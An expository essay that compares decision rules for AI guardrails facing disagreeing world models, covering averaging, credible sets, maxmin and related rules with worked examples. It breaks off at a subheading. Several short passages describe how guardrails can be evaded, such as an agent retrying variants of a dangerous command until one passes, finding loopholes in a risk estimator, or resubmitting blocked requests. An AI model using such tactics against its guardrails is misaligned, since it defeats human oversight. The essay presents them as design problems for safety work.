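# Choosing a decision rule for an AI guardrail when credible world models disagree

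## What a guardrail decides and what it means for world models to disagree

A guardrail is a procedure that checks an AI system's proposed action, given the current situation and what has happened so far, and decides whether the action may go ahead and in what form. The action might be a chatbot's answer to a user, or a command that an agent, meaning an AI that carries out tasks by itself, is about to run on a company's servers. The decision depends on how likely the action is to cause harm. Often several world models, or accounts of how the world works, fit the evidence about equally well but give different odds of harm. The designer then needs a decision rule, a fixed way of getting from conflicting estimates to a single choice.

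Suppose an AI agent managing a company's database asks to delete some records that appear to be duplicates. The simplest guardrail can only allow or block the request. A more useful one has at least two more options. It can allow a restricted form of the action, such as archiving the records for a month instead of erasing them, or it can pass the request to a human administrator. Archiving uses at least some storage space, and a referral takes at least some of the administrator's time, so always choosing these options has drawbacks too.

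It is safer to treat "block" as one more action, with its own odds of harm, than to assume that blocking does no harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) end the episode when their guardrail rejects every available action, which is fine in a simulation. But Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that nobody can safely switch off the controller of a self-driving car on the road, so the system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest that rejection might mean handing over to a simpler AI that is guaranteed to stay within narrower bounds. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, measure the harm of releasing an answer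 relative to withholding it, and warn that this only makes sense where withholding is the conservative option.

### World models, harm and payoffs

A world model, or theory, is a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to future observations and to harm, given an action. Harm here is a yes-or-no event, which the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues leaves the designer to define. A yes-or-no event carries no information about severity, so losing one customer's address counts the same as losing every customer's, unless the designer defines separate events for them.

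In the database example, take two world models. On the "duplicates" model the records are spare copies, and deleting them causes harm with probability 1%. On the "in use" model some other program still reads them, and the probability is 60%. A prior is the weight that each model gets before the evidence comes in, and a posterior is its weight afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior weight ∝ prior weight × probability of the evidence under that model

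Suppose the two models start at 50% each, and the logs then show that no program has read the records for a week. If that had a 90% chance under the "duplicates" model and a 10% chance under the "in use" model, the posterior weights are 90% and 10%. The posterior predictive is the average of the two harm estimates using these weights, which is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%.

To compare actions, the guardrail also needs payoffs, which are numbers for how good or bad each outcome is. The expected payoff of an action under a model is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a harmless deletion is worth +1, a harmful one −10, and leaving the records alone 0. Deletion then has an expected payoff of 0.89 under the "duplicates" model and −5.6 under the "in use" model. For a guardrail, world models disagree when their numbers differ enough that the action is better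 than leaving things alone under one model and worse under the other.

Models can disagree about what counts as harm as well as about facts. In the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, the guardrail considers a range of plausible interpretations of a safety instruction and estimates the probability that an action violates at least one of them.

More data does not always settle a disagreement between world models. The 2024 paper gives an example of two theories, one in which the data show whether harm *occurred* and another in which they show whether harm *was recorded*. As long as the recording works properly, the theories predict the same observations, so the ratio of their posterior weights stays equal to the prior ratio however much data is collected. Yet they disagree completely about an action that disables the recording, which is one of the most important actions for a guardrail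 to judge correctly.

### Risk and ambiguity

Decision theorists separate risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where it is uncertain which probabilities are right. The standard example, which the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, is an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in an unknown proportion. Offered a prize for drawing red or the same prize for drawing black, many people choose red. When the options are "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", many of the same people choose "black or yellow". Each choice looks sensible because its odds are known (30 in 90, then 60 in 90), but no single probability for black fits both. The first choice implies that black is less likely than red, and the second implies that it is more likely. People who choose this way are reacting to the ambiguity itself, and opinions differ on whether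 that is a mistake.

A guardrail faces risk when the probability that a deletion goes wrong is known to be 6.9%. It faces ambiguity when one model gives a probability of 1%, another gives 60%, and there are no firm grounds for weighting them 90% and 10%. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, a chapter on decision theory for economists, adds misspecification, where the models' probabilities are flawed in ways nobody has identified.

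### A committee with one dissenter

Bengio and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to a committee of wise people. Each member has a different theory of the world, and all the theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their harm estimates amounts to a vote with equal weights, which can come out wrong if the member who is right is in the minority.

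If the committee has ten members, and nine say 1% while the tenth says 60%, the average is again 6.9%, and a guardrail that blocks at 10% would allow the deletion. If the tenth member is right, the guardrail has allowed an action that is more likely than not to cause harm. A guardrail that used only the highest estimate would have blocked the deletion, and that estimate would be a guaranteed upper bound on the true probability. But it would also block every action that any one member was worried about. Real theories are not all equally plausible, so the paper corrects for this by counting only theories with enough posterior support. This restriction needs some care to set up.

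### The case for averaging

None of this shows that averaging is a bad rule. It has many advantages, which anyone who wants to replace it should understand.

Averaging at least keeps the 60% in the calculation, which ordinary machine learning can fail to do. According to the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, ordinary training methods often produce a system that assigns all its probability to one explanation of the data when others fit just as well. If that explanation predicts no harm, the system ignores the danger entirely.

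Averaging also keeps decisions coherent, because one set of weights governs all of them. The statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if they were maximising expected payoff under a single set of probabilities.

This carries over to decisions in time. A guardrail that averages can write a full plan in advance ("if the logs show no reads, delete; otherwise leave the records alone"), or it can wait for the logs, update the weights and then choose. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* explains why both lead to the same action. The expected payoff of a plan is a sum with one term for each possible observation, and within each term the models' weights are proportional to their posterior weights. As long as the options open after one observation don't depend on what the plan says to do after another, maximising the sum means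 maximising each term, which is also what a guardrail does if it waits. So a guardrail that averages never reverses its plan just because the expected evidence has arrived. This property is called dynamic consistency, and rules that react to ambiguity can lack it.

### The case against averaging

But all of this takes the weights as given. Savage's conditions guarantee that there are some weights behind a coherent person's choices, but not that those weights are right. Savage himself was uneasy about the vagueness of people's probabilities. In a 1957 letter to the philosopher Karl Popper, he wrote that if he knew a good mathematical model of that vagueness, "I would adopt it, but I despair of finding one."

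To set a guardrail's weights on theories, the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues starts from a preference for simplicity. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. But the length of a theory depends on the language it is written in, and the paper leaves the choice of language open. Changing the language could make a substantial prior on a theory of harm negligible. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) write that they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They also argue that researchers who deal with missing data commonly have little credible basis for choosing a prior. They discuss problems such as survey non-response, not guardrails, but the two theories about recorded harm have the same structure. The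 data can't distinguish between them, so the guardrail's relative weights on the two theories depend entirely on the prior someone chose.

How much this matters depends on the decision. Averaging isn't necessarily reckless, because a designer who is worried about harm can always assign it a larger loss. In the database example, averaging favours deletion, with an expected payoff of 0.24, but if the loss from a harmful deletion is 20 instead of 10, the payoff drops to −0.45 and the guardrail blocks. However, averaging treats a committee whose ten members all assign harm a 6.9% probability the same as the committee with one dissenter. For someone who trusts the weights, this is correct, and the disagreement matters only as a reason to gather more evidence. For someone who doubts the weights, it is a serious defect, because raising the dissenter's weight from 10% to 30% raises the divided committee's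 average from 6.9% to 18.7%, while no reweighting changes the unanimous committee's average.

The right model may also be missing from the collection. The guarantees in the 2024 paper require the true theory to have a nonzero prior. If it doesn't, then in the simple case of independent observations, the posterior settles on the available theories that predict the data most nearly as the true theory would. Those theories might still predict a rare disaster very badly, even if they predict ordinary events well. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that even a perfectly honest posterior can be wrong because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior.

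This last objection applies to every rule, though, not only averaging, because no rule can account for a model that nobody included. Dominitz and Manski stress that, even under the same decision rule, the chosen action can vary markedly with the set of possibilities one admits. A designer can respond by admitting more models, but under a worst-case rule, each addition is another possible reason to block.

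### Who proposes guardrails of this kind

Two research programmes, which overlap in people and ideas, have done the most to draw attention to guardrails based on world models. One is the Scientist AI programme of LawZero, a nonprofit that the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). A Scientist AI explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. The 2025 design has two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an "inference machine" that answers questions by averaging over those theories. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action causes harm, and reject the action if the estimate is too high. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) makes a formal safety case,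 which rests on assumptions, about whether the predictor develops hidden goals. The case does not cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes, such as a guardrail letting a harmful deletion through because it weighted its theories poorly.

The other programme is guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. It has three components: a world model, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where there are weights to average with, and Knightian uncertainty, another name for ambiguity. They list finding a satisfactory way to do this among the key challenges.

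Neither programme has settled on one rule for disagreement. The 2024 paper on harm bounds tries both a guardrail that averages across theories and one that uses the worst credible theory. The 2026 paper works with a single posterior, so it averages. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that, for things as hard to predict as human behaviour, a world model could list possible behaviours without weights, and the verifier would then have to check the specification against each of them. This would apply a worst-case rule to that part of the model and leave ordinary probabilities in the rest.

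### Four rules that take disagreement into account

Decision theory has several established alternatives to plain averaging. Four of them are serious candidates for a guardrail:

- **Maxmin** chooses the action whose expected payoff under its worst credible model is highest.
- **Alpha-maxmin** ranks actions by a weighted mix of their worst-case and best-case expected payoffs, so that the designer can set the degree of pessimism.
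- **Smooth ambiguity** still averages over the models, but makes the models under which an action does badly count for more.
- **Minimax regret** looks at how far each action could fall short of the best available action under each model, and chooses the action whose largest shortfall is smallest.

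## Setting up the decision: credible models, harm estimates and payoffs

All four rules need the same inputs: a list of models to take seriously, an estimate of the harm from each action under each model, and payoffs. Smooth ambiguity also needs weights on the models. The inputs deserve as much care as the rule, because they can determine the decision whichever rule is used.

### Which models are credible

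Before the 2024 paper on harm bounds, Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposed that an AI should not take an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it would cause major harm. The difficulty is deciding which hypotheses count as plausible. If they include every possible computer program, some program will predict disaster from almost any action.

The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues solves this with a cut-off on posterior weight. The guardrail ranks the models from most to least probable and goes down the list, adding up the weights. It keeps a model in the credible set if

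weight of the model ≥ κ × total weight of that model and all models ranked above it

κ is the credibility cut-off, a number between 0 and 1. The paper writes it as α, which in decision theory more often stands for a degree of pessimism. Going down the list, the weights shrink and the running total grows, so once one model fails the test, every model after it fails too. With κ = 1, only the top model passes. A smaller κ admits more models, but the number is always finite, because each new member multiplies the running total by at least 1/(1 − κ) and the total can't exceed 1. If the top model has a weight of 0.55, a κ of 0.1 allows at most 6 models, and a κ of 0.0005 allows at most 1,196.

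Comparing each model's weight with the running total, instead of with a fixed minimum, ensures that the set is never empty, even when thousands of models each have little weight. But this method handles ties badly. In the committee of ten equally plausible members, one of whom thinks the deletion is dangerous, all ten stay in the set if κ is 0.1 or below. If κ is 0.15, only six stay, because the seventh has only one-seventh of the running total. The paper breaks ties arbitrarily, so whether the dissenter counts would depend on the order in which the members are listed.

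A cut-off is optional. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), a paper on predicting what an AI system will do when its world model is unknown, derives bounds that cover every model compatible with the data, whatever its weight. The paper mentions this as a possible limitation. It would be a serious one for a guardrail, because a single far-fetched model that fits the data could block an action.

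### Why the true model usually stays in the set

Dropping models is risky because one of them might be true. Bengio and colleagues prove that if κ is less than δ times the prior weight of the true model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model is in the credible set at every step. The designer chooses δ, the chance they are willing to accept that the true model is ever dropped. The observations don't have to be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it sees next.

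The proof relies on the fact that evidence from the true model can be misleading, but not on average. The number 1 divided by the true model's posterior weight goes up whenever the evidence points away from the truth. If the observations come from the true model, the expected value of this number never increases from one step to the next. The paper compares it to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding.

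Suppose the true model has a prior of 0.01, so the "price" (1 divided by the model's posterior) starts at 100. The posterior falls to 0.0005 only if the price rises 20-fold, to 2,000. If the chance of that ever happening were more than 1 in 20, an investor could make money on average by buying at the start and selling after a 20-fold rise, which is impossible. So with probability at least 95%, the true model's posterior never falls below 0.0005. The running total is never more than 1, so any model whose weight is at least κ passes the test. Any κ below 0.0005 therefore keeps the true model in with probability at least 95%.

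If the true model is in the set, the highest harm estimate in the set is at least as high as the true model's. So if a guardrail blocks every action whose highest estimate exceeds the harm threshold C, then with probability at least 1 − δ it never allows an action whose true probability of harm is above C. Here δ bounds the probability of failure across all steps and actions together, not for each decision separately. Many actions just under the threshold can still add up to a large risk, so controlling the total requires limits on the whole deployment.

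No general argument could do much better than this. The paper constructs a case with two models in which a particular first observation has probability δ under the true model and probability 1 under the other, and both models make identical predictions afterwards. If the true model has a prior of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, there is a 5% chance that the first observation cuts the true model's weight to about 0.0005, and later observations cannot raise it again.

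The credible set also helps with the two theories about recorded harm, which ordinary data cannot distinguish. As κ shrinks, the probability that both theories stay in the set for as long as the recorder works approaches 1. The guardrail can therefore block the first attempt at tampering with the recorder if the true theory counts tampering as harm. Averaging would do so only if the prior on that theory were large enough.

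### A simpler test for independent data

When the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the paper offers a test that doesn't require κ. The guardrail multiplies each model's posterior weight by its harm probability, then uses the harm probability of the model with the highest product as its estimate. After enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true model's harm probability, because the true model eventually has the largest posterior weight. From then on, another model can have a higher product only if its harm probability is higher.

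The theorem's conclusion holds only "after enough data", and the theorem doesn't specify how much is enough. It also assumes that no two models predict exactly the same observations, so it doesn't cover the two theories about recorded harm if the recorder never fails. Finally, it assumes independent data, which an agent that learns as it goes doesn't produce.

### Five models and one action

Suppose five models remain after some evidence has come in, and the guardrail has to judge one action against a harm threshold of C = 0.05.

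| Model | Posterior weight | Running total | Weight ÷ running total | Harm probability | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.00055 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.313 | 0.004 | 0.00100 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.130 | 0.02 | 0.00240 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.052 | 0.3 | 0.01500 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.030 | 0.6 | 0.01800 |

Setting κ = 0.1 keeps the first three models, and lowering it to 0.05 adds the fourth. The posterior predictive is the sum of the last column. The test for independent data selects model 5, which has the highest product.

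| Test | Harm estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credible set, κ = 0.1 | 0.02 | Allow |
| Credible set, κ = 0.05 | 0.3 | Block |
| Posterior predictive | 0.037 | Allow |
| Test for independent data | 0.6 | Block |

So the same evidence and the same threshold give harm estimates that differ by a factor of 30. The result with κ = 0.05 is also sensitive to small changes in the weights. If 0.002 of the weight moved from model 4 to model 5, model 4 would drop out of the set and the estimate would fall from 0.3 to 0.02. The guardrail would then allow the action, even though the shift makes harm slightly more likely on average. Any hard cut-off has this side effect, which is a good reason to check how a decision changes when κ moves a little.

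Neither value of κ gives a strong guarantee that the true model stays in the set. The chance that it ever drops out can be as high as κ divided by its prior. If the five models started with equal priors of 0.2, this limit is 50% for κ = 0.1 and 25% for κ = 0.05. To get it below 5%, κ has to be below 0.01, which lets in all five models and raises the harm estimate to 0.6. The paper also gives a weaker bound that doesn't require building a set. It divides the highest product in the last column by δ times the true model's prior. Here that gives 0.018 / (0.05 × 0.2) = 1.8, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

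### What the guarantee costs

The guardrail has to become much more cautious as the prior on the truth gets smaller. With a prior of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, κ has to be below 0.0005, so a model with a weight of one in 2,000 can block an action. The designer doesn't know which model is true, so has to guess how low its prior might be. Bengio suggests a prior that halves with each bit of a theory's length. Under it, even a true theory of 20 bits, far shorter than any realistic one, would have a prior of about one in a million, and κ would have to be below about one in 21 million.

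Finding such models is also hard. A guardrail that draws models at random from the posterior needs about 2,000 draws, on average, to find one with a weight of 0.0005. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approximating the credible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. They also do not resolve how to limit overcaution, which was severe in their simulations when κ was low. One suggestion is to have a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour so the guardrail can learn that more actions are safe.

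Part of this caution may be unnecessary. In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, which studies how to learn a safe policy from a fixed set of data, Petrik and Russell (2019) point out that a set built to contain the true model gives a bound that holds for every policy at once, although only the bound for the chosen policy matters. The same reasoning applies to a guardrail judging a single action. Suppose model 4 gives a different action a harm probability of 0.6, and the other four models give it at most 0.02. If the guardrail adds models in ranked order until they cover 95% of the weight, it has to include model 4, and the bound is 0.6. But the other four models together have 95% of the weight, so 0.02 is already a 95% bound for this action.

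The tighter bound, though, means that harm is probably low *given these posterior weights*, whereas the guarantee for the credible set holds whichever model is true, provided that model's prior is large enough. Someone who wanted a credible set because they didn't trust the weights would lose much of what they wanted by using the tighter bound.

### How far to trust the harm estimates

So far, each model's harm probability has been given, but in practice a learned system has to estimate it, and the errors don't simply cancel out. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a world model predicts too optimistically. Suppose an agent tries 20 versions of a dangerous command, and each has an independent 5% chance of getting a harm estimate that is mistakenly below the threshold. The chance that at least one gets through is 64%. This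 can happen without the agent intending it, if it keeps trying until a version passes. Bengio and colleagues list a related open problem, which is how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving world-model predictions a larger role did not steadily improve safety. Letting predictions constrain the agent's actions sometimes gave useful protection, but the benefit varied across models and environments. These constraints could also reduce the number of tasks the agent completed, and they cost substantially more to run.

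One response is to track the errors. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a safety filter that adjusts during operation to estimates of its world model's prediction error, and was safer than existing methods in simulation and on hardware. This works for errors that show up in ordinary operation. It's less help with a model that is wrong only about rare disasters, because the model's measured error stays low until a disaster happens.

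### Harm compared with what

A harm threshold also needs a justification, and the natural one is a comparison with the fallback. *Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) considers someone who can either adopt a recommended action or take a safe default with a known loss of C, on a scale from 0 to 1. An analyst gives them an upper bound on the recommended action's loss that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If they adopt the action only when the bound is C or lower, their expected loss is at most C + δ(1 − C). With C and δ both at 0.05, this maximum is 0.0975, almost double the loss from the default. With δ = 0.005, it is about 0.055. So δ should be small compared with C.

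This argument assumes that the loss from the default is known and doesn't depend on which model is true. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues at LawZero replaces the fixed threshold with a direct comparison. Its guardrail estimates the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, once assuming the system releases an answer and once assuming it withholds the answer. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set amount. Both are causal estimates of what would happen if the system released or withheld this answer while treating all other queries as usual.

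The change matters whenever there is some background risk. If harm has a 6% chance of happening whatever the guardrail does, an absolute threshold of 5% blocks every action, including those that would make harm slightly less likely. Comparing the risk of allowing an action with the risk of withholding it avoids this problem. In the five-model example, the posterior predictive probability of harm if the action is allowed was 0.037. If the probability without the action is 0.03, the action raises the log-odds of harm by only 0.22, but if it is 0.001, the rise is 3.6.

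The same increase in the probability of harm raises the log-odds more when that probability is near 0 than when it is moderate. An answer that raises the probability from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by 0.70, while one that raises it from 30% to 40% raises them by only 0.44. A guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would withhold the first answer and release the second, even though the second adds ten times as much probability of harm. A designer may want a limit that is strict about making rare disasters more likely, but the same limit is lenient in situations that are already dangerous. The paper also clips probabilities very close to 0 or 1 before taking logarithms. If the lower clipping bound were one in 100,000, a rise from one in a million to three in a million would be treated as no change.

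The 2026 guardrail averages over models, but models with little weight can still dominate its estimate. In the five-model example, models 4 and 5 together have 8% of the weight and supply 89% of the average harm estimate. The paper also recommends setting the limit conservatively to allow for estimation error. This allowance covers only the gap between the trained predictor and the exact posterior, not mistakes in the posterior itself.

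#### When withholding is dangerous

Bengio and colleagues say that when withholding carries its own risks, the threshold needs separate analysis and an agent needs a conservative default action.

Suppose the company's database is nearly full and has a 20% chance of crashing tonight if nobody frees up space. The agent proposes a hasty deletion with a 25% chance of causing an equally bad outage. Compared with doing nothing, the deletion raises the log-odds of an outage by 0.29, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would allow it. But both risks are high, and calling the administrator might be far safer. The guardrail would miss that option if it only compared the deletion with doing nothing, so it has to compare all the available actions.

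### When the true model is missing

When the true model isn't on the list, the bounds above no longer hold, and the posterior may not settle on the closest model that is. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the coin is fair but the only two models with any weight are biased in opposite directions. Suppose one model gives heads a 90% chance and the other gives tails a 90% chance, with equal priors. Each extra head makes the first model nine times more probable relative to the second, so it is 81 times more probable whenever heads are two ahead. The lead switches between heads and tails indefinitely, so the posterior keeps swinging from near-certainty in one wrong model to near-certainty in the other.

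This is a problem for a guardrail that checks for disagreement. With κ = 0.05, a lead of two heads is enough to remove the second model from the credible set. The guardrail then has only one model and no disagreement to detect, even though no model on the list is right.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the 2024 paper, argues that the assumption can't be checked independently of the guarantee it supports. Verifying that the list contains an adequate model of everything relevant to harm would require verifying that the system's view of the world is adequate, which is the original safety problem. This argument seems right for a system deployed across open-ended domains, but it is less convincing for a narrow task such as finding which programs might read a database table. Engineers can often list all the candidate programs, and a guardrail for that task needs a good model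 only of those programs.

The usual reply is to make the list enormous. Bengio and colleagues (2026) require that some correct model is in the class, and argue that this is reasonable because the class includes anything expressible in natural language, mathematics and code of any length. That makes it much less likely that the true model is missing. But if the correct theory is long, it gets a tiny prior, so κ would have to be tiny too, and the theory may count for almost nothing in an average.

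A trained network can also miss a hypothesis that the exact posterior would include. Bengio considers this more dangerous than wrongly including a bad hypothesis, which only makes the guardrail too cautious. Leaving out a good hypothesis can make it confidently wrong about harm. Drawing more samples from the network won't reveal the omission, because the network rarely produces hypotheses to which it wrongly assigns low probability. Bengio proposes making sure that the network evaluates at least every theory in the human literature, so that it can only miss theories that humans have missed too.

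Decision theorists have tried to build this worry into the decision rule. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020), the decision-maker has a set of well-motivated models but fears that none is correct, so also considers models outside the set when ranking actions. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) represents this fear with a separate parameter, distinct from the weights on the models and the attitude to ambiguity.

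### A payoff table for comparing the rules

Suppose an AI agent proposes to install a software update on all of a company's servers. The guardrail can allow this, restrict it to a staged release that starts with a few servers, or block it. A full installation has a benefit of 100, and a staged release has a benefit of 60 because it is slower. If the update causes harm, the loss is 1,000 in either case.

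There are three credible models. Under M1 the update is harmless. Under M2 it causes harm with probability 4% if the agent installs it everywhere and 1% in a staged release. Under M3 these probabilities are 20% and 8%. The expected payoff of allowing the update under M3 is 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −100, and the other entries are calculated the same way.

| Action | M1 (weight 0.6) | M2 (weight 0.3) | M3 (weight 0.1) | Average |
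|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | 60 | −100 | 68 |
| Staged release | 60 | 50 | −20 | 49 |
| Block | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging picks Allow by a clear margin. If M3's weight rose while M1 and M2 kept their two-to-one ratio, averaging would switch to the staged release at about 27% and to blocking at about 74%. Someone who trusts the weights even roughly therefore has little reason to hesitate over Allow, but someone who thinks M3's weight should perhaps be 30% should choose the staged release.

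Using payoffs also allows the harm limit to differ between actions, which a single threshold can't do. Allowing the update is better than blocking it as long as the probability of harm is below 10%, but the limit for the staged release is 6% because its benefit is smaller and the possible loss is the same. A guardrail with one value of C for both actions would be too strict with the update or too lenient with the staged release.

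The credibility cut-off κ still matters. M3 has 10% of the running total, so it stays in the set if κ is 0.1 or lower. With κ = 0.15 it drops out, and Allow is then the best action under both remaining models, so all four rules would choose it.

The bottom row is all zeros because the table measures every payoff relative to blocking, which is also a choice. This choice can change the decision under maxmin, but not under averaging. Suppose that under M1 the company will lose 500 for an unrelated reason, whatever the guardrail does. Including this loss lowers all three averages by 300 and leaves their order unchanged. Without the loss, the worst cases are −100, −20 and 0, so maxmin blocks the update. With it, the M1 payoffs become −400, −440 and −500, which are now the worst cases, so maxmin allows the update. A loss that the guardrail can't affect shouldn't change what it does, which is a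 good reason to measure payoffs relative to a fallback before applying a worst-case rule.

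## Maxmin and alpha-maxmin: acting on the worst model, or on a mix of worst and best

Maxmin gives each action a score and chooses the action with the highest one:

maxmin score of an action = the lowest of its expected payoffs across the credible models

In the server-update table, maxmin scores Allow at −100, the staged release at −20 and Block at 0, so it blocks the update. Averaging ranked the three actions in the opposite order.

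When a guardrail can only allow or block, and harm always causes the same loss, maxmin is a harm threshold. It ranks installing the update everywhere above blocking it, but only if every credible model puts the probability of harm below the break-even point of 10%. This is the same as blocking whenever the highest credible estimate exceeds C, where C is the benefit divided by the loss.

### Where the rule comes from

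The rule began in statistics, where Abraham Wald in 1950 recommended the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest, at least when the experimenter has no prior or doesn't know it. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal version 1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out which preferences lead someone to behave this way.

They start from a person who ranks actions whose results depend on an unknown state of the world, and they impose five conditions, or axioms. Three are ordinary. The person can rank any two actions without going round in circles, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and an action that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The other two are what make the theory different from Savage's:

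- **Certainty-independence:** mixing two actions with the same sure payoff, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Uncertainty aversion:** if two actions are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

A person satisfies all five exactly when some payoff scale and some set of probability distributions make them a maxmin chooser. If the person also prefers some option to another, there is only one such set (counting sets as the same if they differ only by mixtures of their members).

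Uncertainty aversion is a preference for hedging. Suppose an agent wants to store a backup at one of two data centres, East or West, and two models disagree about which site will fail. A surviving backup is worth 100 and a lost one is worth 0, so each site has a worst case of 0. If half a backup has half the value, storing half the data at each site is worth 50 under both models, which makes splitting strictly better under maxmin. If the models are instead averaged with equal weights, all three options are worth 50.

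Certainty-independence allows the preference for splitting because it covers only mixing with a sure payoff. Ordinary expected-payoff theory rules that preference out with a stronger axiom, which covers mixing with any third action. East and West are equally good, so under the stronger axiom they must stay equally good when each is mixed half-and-half with West. The first mixture is the split and the second is West itself, so the split can be no better than West.

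A guardrail could also hedge by choosing at random between allowing and blocking. This is a bad idea if the agent can resubmit a blocked request, because the request will eventually be allowed. Splitting the action doesn't have this problem.

The theorem takes someone's preferences and derives a set of probabilities that explains them. The designer of a guardrail works in the other direction, using a set of models that fit the evidence to make a choice. Gilboa and Schmeidler also mention this second reading, which connects their result to Wald. But the axioms don't determine which models belong in the set.

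### How much depends on the set

When a κ of 0.15 removes M3 from the set, the worst cases become 60 for Allow, 50 for the staged release and 0 for Block. Removing this one model switches the guardrail's choice from Block, the most cautious option, directly to Allow, the least cautious.

The guardrail's decision can also depend on how someone writes down the models. Suppose M3 is two nearly identical models, each with a weight of 5%. Neither passes a cut-off of 0.1, since the first has only 0.05 / 0.95 = 5.3% of the running total. The guardrail therefore drops both and allows the update, although the total weight on serious harm hasn't changed. Anyone using maxmin with a cut-off should merge near-duplicates before applying the cut-off.

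Maxmin doesn't always block, because its choice also depends on what blocking costs. Suppose faults in the old software cost the company 30 under every model if the update doesn't go ahead. Block now scores −30, so maxmin chooses the staged release, whose worst payoff is −20. It makes this switch once blocking costs more than 20. Subtracting 30 from Block has the same effect on the choice as adding 30 to both of the other actions, so the choice is the same whether or not the designer measures payoffs relative to blocking.

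According to *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, the idea that uncertainty should tilt decisions towards passivity is "sometimes misplaced". A guardrail has that tilt built in if it assigns blocking a payoff of 0 simply because nobody estimated the harm blocking does.

### The case for maxmin

The main attraction of maxmin is that, if the true model is in the set, the expected payoff of the chosen action is guaranteed to be at least its maxmin score, whatever weights the models are given. Averaging doesn't provide this guarantee. It allows the update, which has an average payoff of 68, but the expected payoff is −100 if M3 is true.

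Maxmin also needs no weights when the guardrail makes a decision. This helps most where the evidence can't provide them, as with the two theories about recorded harm, whose relative weights never move from the prior. Building the credible set with a cut-off still requires weights, but only to decide which models to include, so mistaking a model's weight of 30% for 10% often has no effect.

The floor also holds for many unlisted models. *Robust Asset-Liability Management* (2023) shows, for bond portfolios, that adding every mixture of the listed possibilities leaves the maxmin problem unchanged. Expected payoff is linear in the weights, so its lowest value always occurs at one of the original possibilities. For the update, a maxmin guardrail with three models is therefore protected against every possible weighting of them. It is also protected against an unlisted model that gives the full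 installation a 15% chance of harm, since that is milder than M3. The true model doesn't have to be on the list, as long as some listed model gives the chosen action an equal or lower expected payoff. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that builds on maxmin, is also motivated by the hope of coping with a truth outside the models.

Making sure that a list contains a model at least as pessimistic as the true one is much easier than making sure it contains the true one. But the easy way to do this is to add extremely pessimistic models, and maxmin will then block nearly everything.

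### Is maxmin too cautious?

The most common complaint about maxmin is that it ignores how probable the worst model is. M3 would have the same influence with 90% of the weight as it has with 10%. We can gauge the effect by asking what weights would lead a guardrail that averages over the models to choose the same action. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* traces this idea to the statistician I. J. Good. Block has the highest average only if M3 has at least 71% of the weight, even when all the rest is on M2, the less favourable of the other two models. So a designer who accepts maxmin's choice here is acting as if a model with a posterior weight of 10% were more likely than not. If that seems absurd to the designer, they put some trust in the weights and should probably use them.

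A defender of maxmin can answer that the probabilities were already used to decide which models are credible. That is true, but it gives each model either full influence or none. A intermediate approach is to take the worst case over a limited range of weights instead of over single models. If the designer is sure that M3's weight is at most 20%, and M1 stays twice as likely as M2, the worst average is 49 for Allow and 41 for the staged release, so even a maxmin guardrail allows the update. With a limit of 30%, the staged release scores higher, 34 to 31.

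#### A design that uses a range of posteriors

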